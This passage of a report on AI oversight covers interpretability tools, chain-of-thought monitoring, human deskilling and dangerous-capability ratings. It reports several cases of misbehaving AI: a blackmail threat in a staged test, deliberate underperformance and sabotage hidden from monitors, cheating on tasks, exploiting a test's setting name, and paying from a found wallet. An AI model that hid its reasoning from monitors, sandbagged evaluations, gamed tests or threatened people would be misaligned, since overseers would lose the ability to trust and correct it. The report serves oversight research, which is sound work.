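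If every attempt takes two hours and one in four succeeds, each useful explanation takes eight hours of work. Anthropic's monitors send about 50 cases a week to a human. Tracing a single word of the agent's output in each case would take 100 hours, the work of more than three employees, and would give useful insight into 12 or 13 cases. That number would probably be lower in practice, because an agent's records are far longer than the prompts in the study.

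Automation has since removed much of the labour. In May 2025 Anthropic released free tools for making attribution graphs of models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). People still had to group the features by hand, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that most graphs have too many parts for that. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues automated the grouping and labelling. Their system reproduced the capitals result on another model and found groups of features that caused it to give harmful medical advice.

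Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used an even simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. This cost between 3 and 61 cents per graph, while doing it by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. The method found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, an AI judge rated the automated groups at least as easy to interpret as the human ones.

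The 97% is not comparable with the earlier success rate of about a quarter, because researchers already knew how models answer such questions, whereas Lindsey and colleagues were looking for mechanisms nobody had described. Grouping with less effort also can't recover a computation that the replacement model did not capture. The study used a small model, and on arithmetic the groups were too coarse to show the mechanism researchers had already found.

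Automation makes large searches possible. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model select ten for people to read, and found two interesting. Annotating all 1,000 by hand would take one person 33 to 67 weeks at 30 productive hours a week. But people then see only what the model selects, as with any automated monitor.

### Concepts a model can put into words

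A faster technique from Anthropic doesn't try to trace the whole computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. A model processes text in successive stages called layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated:

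J = average of (change in final activity ÷ small change in this layer's activity)

The researchers averaged over many positions in 1,000 sample texts, so that J reflects the activity's general effect rather than its effect in one text. Activity consists of thousands of numbers, so J is a large table of these ratios, called a Jacobian matrix. To get a ranked list of words, the researchers multiply a layer's current activity by J, then apply the step that normally turns the model's final activity into words. They call this method the Jacobian lens, and the patterns it detects the J-space.

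In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was at the top of the list just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the J-space.

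The J-space also holds intermediate steps that the model never writes down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

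Anthropic has used the technique to look for misbehaviour. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. It may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the test, although suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways.

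The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it can screen large numbers of transcripts. It has serious limitations: it detects only concepts that match a single token, some of its lists make no sense, and a list doesn't show how its words are related. "Blackmail" on a list could mean that the model is planning blackmail or reading about someone else's.

Well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. Monitoring the J-space might also miss a harmful habit that training had strongly reinforced. For reasons like this, they don't consider such monitoring sufficient.

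Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' commentary in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. But outsiders can't repeat the blackmail experiment on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access to the model's internals.

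### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is much easier to read than an attribution graph because it is in ordinary language. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so on a long task it writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps. A complicated plan is therefore likely to leave traces in the text, as happened with the OpenAI model that paid from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found.

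But the text can leave out important steps, since a model can reason briefly without writing anything, as in the spider example. It can also describe steps that never happened. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to invent steps that led to that answer. Researchers can test a chain of thought by changing one of its steps. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that step.

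Training can make the chain of thought less informative. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 exercises and writes down its plan in 80 of those 100. Its developer penalises it whenever a monitor finds such a plan, and after further training the monitor finds only eight. The model may now cheat in ten exercises and write down its plan in eight, or it may still cheat in 100 but write down its plan far less often. Either change reduces the penalties, and the developer can't tell from the monitor's count which one happened. Rewarding short reasoning could also remove useful evidence, even if the developer only wants to save computing power.

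Some developers have recognised this weakness since at least 2025. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a paper that year calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal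 monitors.

These tests show what the model can do when instructed, and OpenAI has not reported that the model hides its reasoning this way during ordinary work. The company found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

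That last result is harder to interpret if the monitor relied on the chain of thought. If it caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, for example, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved two thirds as often as Sol, rather than half as often. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, and concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

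Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so allows more computation before each word. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts feared other companies would copy this design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. A company that followed such a standard alone could lose customers to a competitor with a more efficient but less readable model.

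### Whether interpretability can catch up

Lindsey and colleagues believe researchers can close the gap in understanding by working on the known limits of their methods. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model as often as they like and change any part of the model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Annotating a graph used to take hours of work and now costs less than a dollar, which also supports their optimism.

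The opposing argument is that models will become more complex faster than the methods improve. Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple answers involve an enormous number of interacting parts, and they expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be harder to predict. If a method took a year to adapt to each new design, it would always be a year behind the newest models. And if AI systems do most of the interpreting, people may get explanations they can't check.

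The two sides could test their predictions by measuring how often an audit finds a serious hidden fault. If p is the probability that a model has such a fault before the audit, and d is the probability that the audit would find it, then:

probability of a fault after a clean audit = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

This assumes that the audit raises no false alarms. The table starts from an invented 10% probability of a fault.

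| Chance that the audit finds a fault | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Lindsey and colleagues say that if their 2025 methods found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, which corresponds to the top of the table. Researchers could measure the methods' detection rate by planting faults, as they can for an automated monitor. One team would train hidden faults into models, and another would look for them without knowing what they were or reading the chain of thought.

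The optimists would have a strong case if detection rates rose with each new generation of models, the hours of expert work per audit stayed the same or fell, and the methods also worked on new designs such as looped Transformers. If the methods kept improving on old models but found fewer faults in each new one, the evidence would favour those who expect models to outgrow human understanding.

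## Whether people who rely on AI keep the skill to check it

Automated monitors, proof checkers and interpretability tools all leave some judgements to people, who need practice to make those judgements well. If AI does the everyday work, they get less practice. Researchers have begun to measure the effect on doctors and programmers, with mixed results.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers faced the problem of operators losing skill long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the work requires more skill than usual. But an operator who has spent months watching a machine may no longer have even ordinary skill.

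Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, gave two reasons why operators can lose the skills they need to check an automated system. Physical skills such as timing get worse without use, so an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they acquire it mainly by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She pointed out that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her time, and that later generations would lack their experience.

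Watching for rare faults is hard even for a skilled person. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Having them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can detect the faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

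In her paper, she argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment. She also writes about operators who may have seconds or minutes to react, whereas a programmer can often stop an agent and think for an hour.

### Pilots who trusted the automation

Even experts who still have their skills may not use them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that in classic flight-simulator studies, professional pilots overlooked problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without checking them. The pilots made errors in about 55% of the cases where they had the information to catch the mistake.

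The article doesn't report how many pilots took part, or how often pilots without the automated aid made the same errors. The 55% figure is good evidence that experts can have automation bias, but without that comparison we can't tell how much the automation added to their error rate.

Automation bias and loss of skill also need different remedies. Holding pilots accountable for their decisions may make them look at an instrument they still know how to read, but it won't help a pilot who has forgotten what a normal reading is. Researchers have to test people without the automation to measure a loss of skill.

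### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made such a comparison at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off others, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

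The study covers 19 doctors who averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compares about three months before the clinics introduced AI with the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change. The main comparison involves 1,443 patients whom the doctors examined without AI.

| Period | AI during the examination | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
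|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If lost skill explains the whole fall, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regularly using AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

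The study can't prove this, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

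Some of the detailed results also suggest that lost skill is not the whole explanation. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived. AI may have only partly made up for the doctors' lost skill, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. On these figures, the women account for about two thirds of the drop in detections, and a rate as unusually high as their starting one tends to fall back towards the average whether or not anyone uses AI.

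### What critics and later studies found

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of medical deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. In a reply to letters about the study, they call their work "hypothesis-generating".

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in one of the letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They argue that this shift is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at these other tasks.

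A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the first and last periods almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors.

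Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors also did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last period.

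Other studies are more reassuring but not strong enough to settle the question. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but the study included only six people.

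### Programmers learning with and without AI

AI can also prevent people from learning a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with a randomised trial, which is much better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

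Programmers who used AI scored 50% on the quiz on average, compared with 67% for those who didn't, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. This makes sense, because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one.

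How people used the assistant made a large difference.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
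| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who used AI to understand the code scored 69% on average, about the same as those without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged 33%. But Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to AI, not how people used it, so more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions, and the groups are tiny. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, which suggests that thinking matters more than time spent.

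The programmers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a year later. They also had less reason to learn the library than if their jobs had depended on it. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less participation than a chat assistant, but they did not test this.

### How agents may weaken their overseers

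*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make oversight difficult and also weaken the skills people need for it. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it largely determines when users get involved. Users start approving steps by habit and do less of the underlying work, so they become worse at recognising a bad step.

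Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Suppose tired users approve 80% of detailed plans but 95% of short, confident summaries. If the developer treats approval as a sign of success, training will favour the summaries, even if they hide more faults. The next users will have less to examine and will approve even more.

This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent. Much of their evidence on declining abilities comes from chatbots, medicine and people's own reports. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users something to evaluate, while an agent gives them actions to authorise in a plan already under way. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time.

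Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for both developers and employers. A developer could have users record their own judgement before they see the agent's, require explicit approval for serious actions, and group related steps so that users can review them together. An employer could schedule breaks and regular work without AI, rotate reviewers between tasks, and stop rewarding them for how much they approve. It could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without checking any better.

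### Whether a small group of experts is enough

It may not matter if most people lose a skill, as long as a small trained group keeps it. Societies have long depended on systems that few people understand. Most airline passengers can't fly a plane, and most people who use electricity couldn't run a power station. Van de Sande and colleagues compare the change in doctors' skills to the effects of calculators and autopilot.

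Relying on a small group of experts works when they can do a job on everyone's behalf, such as certifying an aircraft design or testing an automated monitor. It doesn't work as well when every case needs its own judgement. A hospital, for example, can't send a thousand scans a day to three people. Each field also needs its own group, since the roughly 1,100 AI safety specialists in McAleese's estimate could not take over from radiologists.

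A small group also has to replace its members, and juniors usually become experts by doing the simpler work that employers now give to AI. Suppose a profession has 100 experts who each work for 20 years, so five retire every year. Employers hire 20 juniors a year, of whom five become experts after ten years of practice. If AI then leads employers to hire only four juniors a year, the number of experts stays at 100 for a decade, because people already in training replace those who retire. After that, only one new expert arrives each year, and the group shrinks to 80 by 15 years after the hiring cut and to 20 by 30 years after it. If employers hire more juniors only once they notice the shortage, those juniors need another ten years to become experts.

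Employers have a good reason to give AI to juniors. In the Norwegian trial, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend prioritising it for trainees and doctors early in their careers. But in a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend that trainees also have regular sessions without AI. A hospital could do both, though doctors might miss more polyps in the sessions without AI unless a senior doctor also watched the screen.

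Training juniors on simulators and old cases would avoid that risk, but the employer would have to pay them for work that produces nothing, and may then lose them to competitors that don't pay for training. A small group of experts could therefore be enough, but probably only if a regulator or professional body makes employers pay for the training. The EU AI Act requires competent overseers, but according to the World Economic Forum article, it is largely written as if the relationship between their competence and what the machines can do will stay stable.

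### Practice without AI, rotation and planted errors

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if they can't. No study described here compares people who had such practice with similar people who didn't. The Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using AI as before they started, which is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that kept using AI.

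The Polish study is a reason to doubt that rotation is enough. Its doctors alternated between days with and without AI, which is close to one of the rotations Mitchell and colleagues propose. After AI was introduced, they did 47% of their examinations without it, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, doing almost half the work unaided did not prevent it.

Practice without AI is also hard to enforce. In the first pilot study for the programming trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. Employees with a deadline would also be tempted to use AI.

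Planted errors would at least show whether a reviewer still notices faults. In the earlier staffing example, a reviewer who checks 180 actions a day meets a serious fault only every five or six working days. If the employer adds one planted error per 100 actions, the reviewer sees almost two a day, or 50 in about six weeks. A reviewer who catches 35 of those 50 has an estimated detection rate of 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. Checking the planted errors takes about 1% of the reviewer's time, and someone must also invent realistic errors and make sure none of them takes effect.

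Mitchell and colleagues don't report how well planting errors works for people who supervise agents. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may keep trusting the system, but they could also dismiss a real error as a test.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. An employer could run a simpler trial by randomly assigning half its code reviewers to a weekly session without AI. Six months later, it would test all the reviewers by having them look for hidden faults in the same programs without AI.

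## Rating models by tests for dangerous capabilities

Skilled reviewers are scarce, so developers and governments need to know which models require the most oversight. The leading AI companies rate each new model by the serious harm it could do or help someone do. Their ratings depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability set in advance. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

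### From a named harm to a release decision

Each company has its own terms, but the procedure is broadly the same:

1. Name a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
2. Set a threshold by describing what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely.
3. Test the model with its safeguards removed.
4. Compare the results with the threshold.
5. Choose safeguards to match the rating, and decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions.

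Testers remove a model's safeguards because someone who steals or tricks the model may get around them. Filters that check the model's answers are easy to switch off, but refusals are harder to remove because the model learned them in training. Developers can train a version that refuses very little, or adjust the scores to account for refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four tests of whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI based the tests' thresholds on human experts' scores.

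| Test | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scores above or below the threshold on the test of hands-on knowledge depending on how its refusals are counted. OpenAI counts them as successes, which gives the highest score the model could have reached. Counted this way, three of the four scores exceed their thresholds, and OpenAI rated Astra High for biology, one level below Critical.

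The Critical level covers help for experts who want to create a new biological threat, and is harder to turn into a test score. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for three new tests at this level after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that this was difficult. Astra scored below all of these thresholds, though a different panel might have chosen different ones.

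### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Acting before there was proof that Astra was dangerous makes sense when a few weeks of unnecessary precautions would do far less harm than a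 serious attack.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but this was weak evidence because the model might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

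The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools, then monitored it for safety and checked the results without giving hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

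Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests used different targets and perhaps different definitions of "hardened". OpenAI's threshold also requires success against "many" systems but doesn't give a number. Someone applying the threshold more strictly could have rated Astra only High on the same evidence, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating.

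OpenAI made the final decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership agreed. Outsiders can't repeat the laboratory attacks because OpenAI has withheld the products' names and the methods while the flaws remain unpatched. But it has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they exist. AISI tested how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

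When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitors outside the model have to stop the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

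### Claude Opus 5.5 and new weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can take the place of the few highly specialised experts who could design a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 rating is a precaution, given because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that Anthropic had treated as CB-1. Anthropic based the CB-2 decision mainly on the experience of experts who tried to use the model for difficult scientific work. According to Anthropic (2026), the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented studies because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users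 without the right expertise did not notice.

Anthropic reached this judgement largely by comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which had similar results and the same weaknesses, so the rating is only as reliable as the one for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the earlier model probably did not reach CB-2. But it criticises Anthropic for relying so much on the subjective opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that human participants in one automated test on designing RNA had two to ten times the model's resources, so the comparison may have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do.

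Comparing each model with the last can also hide gradual progress. If five successive models each improve by 8%, no single step looks alarming, but the fifth is 47% better than the starting point. Anthropic was already less certain in June, when it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in its card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

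Whether that kind of help crosses the threshold depends on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, reports that an earlier version focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version is met only if the model can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, and Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold.

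Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5.5 go further than would be expected from its CB-1 rating alone. They also restrict biological research that could be used for good or harm, as the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did. This reduces the damage if the CB-2 judgement is wrong, but it also hinders legitimate biologists to some extent.

Outsiders could check less of this decision than of OpenAI's. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, but only for its effect on AI research. It had access for ten business days, used five tasks and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The review of Mythos 5.1 found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its CB-2 judgement for that model. OpenAI, by contrast, had SecureBio test Astra's biological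 abilities with the filters switched off.

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act starts from a much simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

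A common approximation for language models is:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion weights, it would take 1.08 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and an official can check it against the company's records without knowing any virology. This helps considerably in an office with about 40 people in its safety unit.

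But the amount of computation doesn't show what a model has learned. A developer with better data or methods can produce a more dangerous model with fewer operations. The measure also doesn't account for safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with the same training, but Anthropic restricts Fable's use in biology and cybersecurity and offers Mythos only to approved users. The threshold is most useful for deciding which models need testing, and tests like those for Astra and Opus 5.5 are then needed to establish what each model can do.

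### Why the same model gets different scores

The result of a test depends partly on the software around the model. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar puzzle games, published two scores for Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information is available to the model. The lower score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the higher one would be more relevant for rating a danger, since an attacker would choose the best software available.

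Cheating can affect a test result even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 60% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is then shorter than, equal to or longer than the length of these tasks, respectively. None of these choices is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show that the model can do the intended task, but getting around the rules of a security test may itself demonstrate a dangerous ability.

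In July 2026 AISI warned that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models when they use low-budget tests, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve. Allowing more attempts can also reveal capabilities that a short test misses. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but a 98% chance in 200. An attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay for 200 attempts.

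Test designers make mistakes too. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or deliberately do worse. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to get questions about dangerous subjects wrong, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the answers it got wrong on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this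 in secret. Astra did worse in this experiment because it was told to, so its ratings may be unaffected.

Another experiment shows why good behaviour is hard to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, as OpenAI hopes, or it may have left the targets alone because it recognised the trap. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to its system card that not having observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

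### Finding no danger and showing that there is none

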